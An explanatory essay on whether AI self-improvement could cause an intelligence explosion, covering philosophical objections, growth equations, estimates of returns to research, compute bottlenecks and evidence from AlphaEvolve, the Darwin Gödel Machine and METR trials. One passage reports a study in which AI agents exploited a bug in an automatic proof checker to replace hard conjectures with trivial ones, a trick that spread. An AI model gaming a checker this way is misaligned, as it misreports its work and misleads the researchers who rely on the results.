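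He offers little evidence for proportionality. He suggests that the small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

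Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the effort that goes into improving AI from the difficulty of improving it. In Thorstad's summary,

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If effort doubles but each gain also takes twice as much, intelligence rises no faster than before. An intelligence explosion therefore requires optimization power to keep growing faster than recalcitrance.

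In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He defended the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much chip research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He finds some of Bostrom's other reasons plausible but too weak, such as the suggestion that a system could learn from the whole Library of Congress, since people already have the library and it has helped them only to a limited extent. These criticisms count against Bostrom's forecast but not against his formula, which works equally well if recalcitrance rises.

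### Programs that rewrite themselves, and AI that does research

"Self-improvement" can mean that a program rewrites its own code. The purest example is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. One part of the program pursues a goal while another searches for a mathematical proof that a particular change to the program would earn more reward than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the part that searches for proofs.

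Such a machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help. But the proof is only as reliable as the machine's description of its hardware and surroundings, and nobody knows how to write a description good enough to prove that a change to a language model will make it a better assistant. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems also imply that some helpful changes may have no proof.

Engineers have therefore replaced proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the software around a language model and uses benchmarks to identify the better versions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that most such self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one method, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models have often made their reasoning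 worse by revising it. Some of these experiments are a few years old, but the difficulty remains that a system must be able to recognise an improvement before it can build on it.

Tests can also reward the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but had no power to punish the cheats. If the researchers had used the checker's results to choose which agents to develop further, they would have selected for cheating as well as mathematical ability.

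Self-improvement can also mean that AI does more and more of the research behind the next AI system. A company's current model might write training code, plan experiments and analyse results for its successor, which would do the same for the model after that. No program has to edit itself, and people can remain involved. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of this process are already under way.

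A language model could presumably help build a better one without understanding its own network, since engineers built today's models without understanding how their own brains work. This kind of self-improvement requires much less self-knowledge than full self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fully self-improving program may need to simulate its own workings, which today's language models can do only in part.

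### Three routes

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could contribute to better AI, and compare each with something that made people more capable.

**Better designs.** AI can improve the code, training methods and chips of later systems, much as genetic evolution changed the brain. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs, and automatic tests select the best ones. It has found improvements to circuits in production chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, the calculation that takes up most of a neural network's training. This route could matter far more for AI than it has for people, because engineers can change an AI system's code in seconds, while human genes change very slowly.

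**Better data.** AI can also produce data that later systems learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves immediately, so the next search began with better suggestions. After many rounds, AlphaZero played better than any human, although its basic design had not changed. The search was essential because models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

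A group of AI agents might improve itself through **better division of labour**. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand. Similarly, the agents might hand routine checking to a smaller specialist model and use the computing power saved to run more research agents. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter. Today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often little more than the same model given different instructions.

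AlphaZero also illustrates an objection from Toby Walsh's paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Walsh accepts that AI may surpass people, but argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without learning anything about designing Go programs. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it does not explain how a human-level system would become a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy concedes that the objection is probably Walsh's strongest. The objection applies less to current models than to AlphaZero, because companies train current models directly on programming, a large part of AI research.

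### Why start at human level?

A machine that matched the people who design AI could at least continue their work. The idea of a threshold is older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below some critical level of complexity, which he never defined precisely, could build only machines simpler than themselves. Machines above that level might build more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive".

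Walsh objects that there is nothing special about human intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that any computer can. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and laptops do not design their successors, so this ability is not enough for self-improvement.

The threshold could be below or above human level. Chalmers allows that a system with much less overall intelligence could start the process if it were good enough at designing other systems. In his survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) considers the possibility that a machine might have to be well above human level to understand itself. People have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces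 intelligence. For AI that does research, however, the relevant level is that of a competent AI researcher.

One competent artificial researcher would make little difference, but Genewein and colleagues think a great many copies might. If AI research came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace, as chip research did, training that many people would take years. A company with an artificial researcher could start the extra copies within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, after about 15 months the larger team would cost no more than the original team did at the start.

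Greater speed could add to this. In an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, computers double in speed after every two years of design work. Once human-level AI does the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. In practice, chip factories would not speed up along with the AI, and physics limits how fast any computer can run.

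Walsh objects that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence", giving the example of a dog that thinks faster but still cannot play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn to play if somebody could train it for thousands of years, which is hard to believe and impossible to check. A better answer is that the artificial researchers in this scenario can already do research. A thousand of them, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do much more of it, even if none had an idea that a good human scientist couldn't have. They would still have to wait for experiments, and copies of one model would share its blind spots.

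### Is intelligence only in the brain?

François Chollet challenged a different assumption in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence develops for a particular body, environment and culture, and cannot be separated from them. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and a child who grew up without other people would not learn to speak. No one has built a machine more intelligent than themselves just by thinking hard. Societies do this kind of work over generations, with libraries, tools and colleagues, so improving a machine's "brain" would remove only one of many limits on what it could achieve.

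Chollet's argument is a strong objection to a seed AI that rewrites itself in isolation. It is weaker against AI that works inside a large company, where the AI starts with much of what people have written and can use the company's software, computers and staff. Many copies working together could also build up a shared store of tools and results, much as a society does. But the argument still implies that chips, data and experiments will hold back the research unless they improve along with the models.

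Walsh also appeals to ultimate limits, such as the laws of physics and problems that no computer can solve. These limits are real but may be far beyond human ability, and a superintelligence could outperform people without solving the problems that no computer can solve. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. On diminishing returns, Yampolskiy observes that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. But that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so unlimited growth can still be too slow to count as an explosion.

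### The abstraction barrier

AI systems trained mainly on human writing might be unable to go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and credit it to co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but containing only the science known before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People developed such concepts over centuries by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them, whereas a language model receives the finished concepts in its training data.

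Nobody can run this experiment, because scholars before Newton wrote far too little. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is the best available evidence against a low barrier. An OpenAI model proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it, can break down in finite time. AI also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. As with the cycle double cover conjecture, AI had no human proof of either result to imitate.

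These results don't rule out a barrier at more demanding kinds of creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing set of concepts and creating a new set. Genewein and colleagues class AI's proofs so far as mostly the first two kinds, since people had already defined the objects and stated the questions. Hassabis has proposed a harder test, whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

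AI may not need to invent new concepts to improve itself, at least at first. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than from breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI that could only explore existing ideas could therefore still speed up much of the work, and many copies of it might together achieve more than any research group today. It would struggle if progress came to depend on a new concept that people had not yet supplied. New concepts about the physical world also have to be tested by experiment, which could slow progress in some fields to the pace of those experiments.

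### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. They make the strong claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Accelerating growth rarely lasts long. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the accelerating growth of world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the population is now only a little over eight billion. Thorstad argues that research gets harder, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that resources and physical laws will eventually limit growth. Defenders of the claim therefore need strong evidence that rapid growth would continue despite these obstacles, and he does not think Chalmers or Bostrom provides it.

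He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only a linear rise in playing strength on the Elo scale. The Elo evidence is weaker than it looks, because every 400 points added to a player's rating multiplies their expected odds by ten. The same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

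More modest claims also need less evidence. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". AI that made ten years of AI progress in two would fall far short of the explosion he rejects, but it would leave governments and companies little time to adapt. His objections give good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't establish whether it would slow just above human level or far beyond it. Good's argument fails as a proof because it assumes that each improvement will make the next one possible without much loss. People can try to measure whether that is true of AI research.

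## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

Economists have equations for how research improves technology, and several economists have recently applied them to AI that does AI research. The equations replace Good's assumption with two quantities: how much harder each improvement makes the next one, and how much more research each improvement makes possible.

### Jones's equation

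Most of these models start from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

When economists apply it to AI, the symbols usually have these meanings:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a developer can reach the same level of ability with half the compute.
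- Ȧ is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

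Training efficiency has risen quickly so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. But the number of researchers also grew quickly over those years, so the figure does not show what a fixed number of researchers would have achieved.

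In Jones's equation, percentage growth always slows if the number of researchers is fixed, so a field has to keep hiring to keep growth steady. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of A requires about 59% more researchers. With the same λ but β at 0.8, each doubling requires about 2.5 times as many researchers as before.

Real industries have had to hire in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that steady progress took ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. The 18-fold rise in chip research effort comes from their paper. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Growth can speed up even as ideas get steadily harder to find, if each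 improvement brings in enough new researchers.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI can do every part of AI research as well as people can. The amount of research labour then depends on how many artificial researchers a company can run, which is its compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its AI:

L = C × A.

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on this step, which Ord traces back to Solomonoff's work in the 1980s. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

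Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^s, where s = 1 + λ − β.

If compute stays fixed, s determines whether progress speeds up. When s is 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. When s is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and when s is below 1, each is slower. s is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

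The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Growth in researchers needed per doubling | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| Growth in researchers supplied per doubling | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.15 times |
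| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 93 months | No finite time | No finite time |

The 93 months are the sum of a series in which each term is 0.87 times the last: 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite on that date. Ord takes the date as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before then, though it might fit well until efficiency had risen by several orders of magnitude.

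The starting speed matters as much as s over any period a government would plan for. If a large force of artificial researchers cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, every time in the table would shrink twelvefold. Even with β at 0.8, where progress fades, efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in 20 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also distinguishes speed from self-amplification. A laboratory with ample compute and staff can progress rapidly without a self-amplifying loop, and a self-amplifying loop may at first be too slow to notice.

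This literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent s, while Eth and Davidson, two researchers who have written on AI research automation, use it for λ ÷ β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so an r above 1 always means acceleration, but other values are not comparable. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 in Ord's sense and 1.5 in theirs. The ratio λ ÷ β, called "returns to research" below, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

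Human history offers a rough precedent for the loop. Ord describes a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. That loop weakened once richer families chose to have fewer children, although technology kept improving. The loop in AI research could also weaken if developers used their efficiency gains for purposes other than research, such as serving customers.

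Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in research labour, not in intelligence, because in the equation efficiency gains give a company more artificial researchers but not cleverer ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, suggests that the equation may instead greatly overestimate what a huge number of mediocre artificial researchers would achieve. If only the total amount of labour counted, enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

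### Why the cycles have to keep getting shorter

Jones's equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test the system and start using it. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity by a particular date.

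If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into 93 months. Each brings a finite improvement, so the total improvement is finite too. A can therefore grow towards a vertical asymptote, a date by which it passes every finite level, only if generation times shrink towards zero.

Generation times also have to shrink fast enough. Suppose successive generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12 ÷ n months. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation is vastly better than the last. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's argument, infinitely many fit into 24 months. Efficiency would then pass every finite level within two years, even if each generation added only the same fixed amount.

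A minimum generation time would eventually stop the acceleration in the table's accelerating case. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, but none can take less than three months. The first ten doublings still take 70 months. After that, efficiency doubles every three months, and by month 93 it has risen about 130,000-fold instead of reaching infinity. It would still be growing about 16-fold a year, but at a constant rate.

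Ord thinks growth of this kind is much more likely than a true asymptote. He describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the loop, and settles into a faster exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter. Progress eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit set by their chips, algorithms or training data. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve.

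Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be more than 300 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite. Measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote, a date at which the measure would become infinite, because that depends on later returns.

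The minimum generation time depends on which part of AI is improving. In Ord's examples, it is seconds for AI that rewrites the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops don't change the model itself, so their gains would probably run out soon.

Retraining is therefore an important limit. Developers can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model faster or a better model in the same time, but they cannot get the full benefit of both. Eth and Davidson considered AI that repeatedly speeds up its own training. Ord accepts that this would shorten the loop for a while, but expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

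Burtsev expresses the same limit through a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here, a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers cannot raise that maximum unless it raises R or shortens the cycle.

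R may be higher for the whole industry than for any one company. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that laboratory and another 0.4 times as large at its rival, through published papers, staff who change jobs and shared software. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked in isolation, but together their combined gains would grow by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

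### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour but its experiments still share the same chips, most of that labour might sit idle until chips are free.

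Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. When research labour L and experimental compute E have equal weight, research output is

(½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity.

The table shows what happens to output when labour rises a hundredfold and compute does not change.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research output |
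|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace compute at all) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

When the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output. Whether self-improvement can continue on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has reliably estimated. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. In one version of their analysis, the two inputs are good substitutes, but in the other, which accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, labour can hardly replace compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

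The two versions differ over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, artificial researchers could run many small tests and choose carefully which methods to scale up. If such methods often fail at full size, every important idea needs an expensive trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

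Some improvements also work only at large scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who traced the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger, and only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every size. If that pattern continues, better algorithms may achieve little while training compute stays fixed.

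But past researchers expected to have much more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find better ways to use small training runs, as university labs with small budgets already do to some extent. The last decade therefore may not be a good guide to what a company could do if it couldn't get more chips.

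AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If a training process has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI improves one until it needs almost none, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the parts AI cannot improve use most of the compute. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a chip that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

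Extra AI researchers may run out of easy improvements too. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first gains for much less, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This resembles a high β or a low λ for AI labour in Jones's equation, since the agents soon used up the ideas they could find. A more capable model might find others, so the result is better evidence about buying more work from an existing model than about building a better one.

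Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps, but a developer can get most of that benefit only once. Data for later training, such as practice problems with automatic marking, may be easier to expand because AI can help write the problems. Genewein and colleagues think systems could also learn from their own activity in simulations and the real world. This kind of training works best on tasks with checkable results, so progress in programming and mathematics could accelerate well before progress in work that needs human judgement.

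### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, the returns were about 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. This ratio also estimates λ ÷ β, so a value above 1 suggests that self-improvement would accelerate, as long as AI can do all the research and nothing else runs short.

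In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the returns are between 1 and 4. Tadepalli compares this with several other estimates. Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models in 2025.

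| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

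Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Tadepalli's figure could easily change depending on which input mattered. Each year, the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. But the number of chips also grew, by about 3.3-fold a year according to Cunningham and colleagues. If compute had been the input that mattered, the same calculation would give about 0.8.

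Tadepalli adds a condition that the other estimates leave out. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, as well as becoming cheaper to run. Otherwise, the tasks that still need people eventually slow all the rest. Efficiency still has to improve, because without it the company spreads the same amount of artificial labour over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the growth in this share from METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.

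The central estimate for this second condition is 3.45, well above the required 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range for each input, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on weak data and on the ranges chosen. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that better data on the cost of running AI would be especially useful. The model omits experimental compute, which could make acceleration less likely, and the possibility that AI will become better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make it more likely.

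### Loops through chips and money

All these estimates concern software and hold the supply of chips fixed. But better AI can also help design chips, and it can earn money that its owners spend on more chips. The research group Forethought calls these the chip technology and chip production loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%.

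The loops also strengthen one another. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth accelerates if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns, so a software loop that would fade on its own can still contribute to acceleration. In their simulation based on recent trends, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

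Full automation of software research is a very strong starting assumption, and Ord's objection about generation time applies to the equations behind the six-year figure. The loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they require building power stations and chip factories. A company could complete the software loop several times before a new factory opened. By contrast, the physicists who built the Chicago reactor, Yudkowsky's example, already had all the uranium they needed.

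Even a successful software loop might produce only limited progress. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These figures are judgements informed by a model, not measurements, but they are far from predicting either a quick fade or unlimited growth.

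### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a small difference, such as the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

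Their condition for acceleration multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from efficiency > 1.

They set the returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute, which means that doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The remaining number, how much research effort rises with each point, has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for self-improvement to accelerate.

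The 15% figure comes from the fact that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. When the returns to research are 1, keeping the same pace of progress therefore takes about 15% more research effort for each point gained. If each new point makes research more than 15% more productive, AI supplies more than the extra effort required, and progress speeds up. If the gain is smaller, people have to supply the rest of the effort or progress slows down.

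Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the rise would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

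They think the engineers' answers were probably too high. Research also needs compute, so making the staff four times as productive would not produce four times as much research. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that efficiency triples each year. Genewein and colleagues report estimates of threefold to sixfold annual growth, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold. If research inputs still triple each year, these estimates change the threshold as follows.

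| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated 9% is well below the threshold in the top row, about level with it in the middle row and above it in the bottom row. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so inputs may now be growing much faster than before.

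The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total would still be close to fourfold, but the most recent gains would already be at the threshold. To find out whether the gains are growing in this way, companies would have to measure how much each new model adds to their research when they start using it.

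## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving computer programs, had shortened the training of Gemini, the company's family of language models. An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a second program that scores the result. Gemini models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited version, stores the best ones, and gives some of them to the models as starting points for further edits.

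One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplied matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a short piece of code that chips run over and over. Chips split large matrices into tiles that fit in their fastest memory, and the best way to split them depends on their shape. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because, as these figures imply, the kernel took only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is worth a lot to a company that trains very large models, but it does little to make the next improvement come sooner.

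The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang's team presented in the same month, applies a similar search to an AI agent's own code. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads records of the agent's failed tasks and suggests a change, such as a tool for editing part of a file instead of the whole file. The agent then rewrites its own code, and the new version tries to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench. Versions that still work join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes has an excellent descendant. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems, compared with 20% for the first one.

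Both systems left most of the work of making an AI model to people. The Darwin Gödel Machine never retrained its language model, and people wrote the benchmark and the procedure for picking agents. With AlphaEvolve, engineers chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and decided which results to use in Gemini. However, Zhang's team found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores rose less when the original agent proposed every change, so the later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs.

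### Trials with human developers

People still do most AI research, with help from AI tools. METR ran the best-known trial of such tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

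The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is only of historical interest. It matters more that the developers misjudged their own speed, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

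Surveys are easier to run, but in May METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

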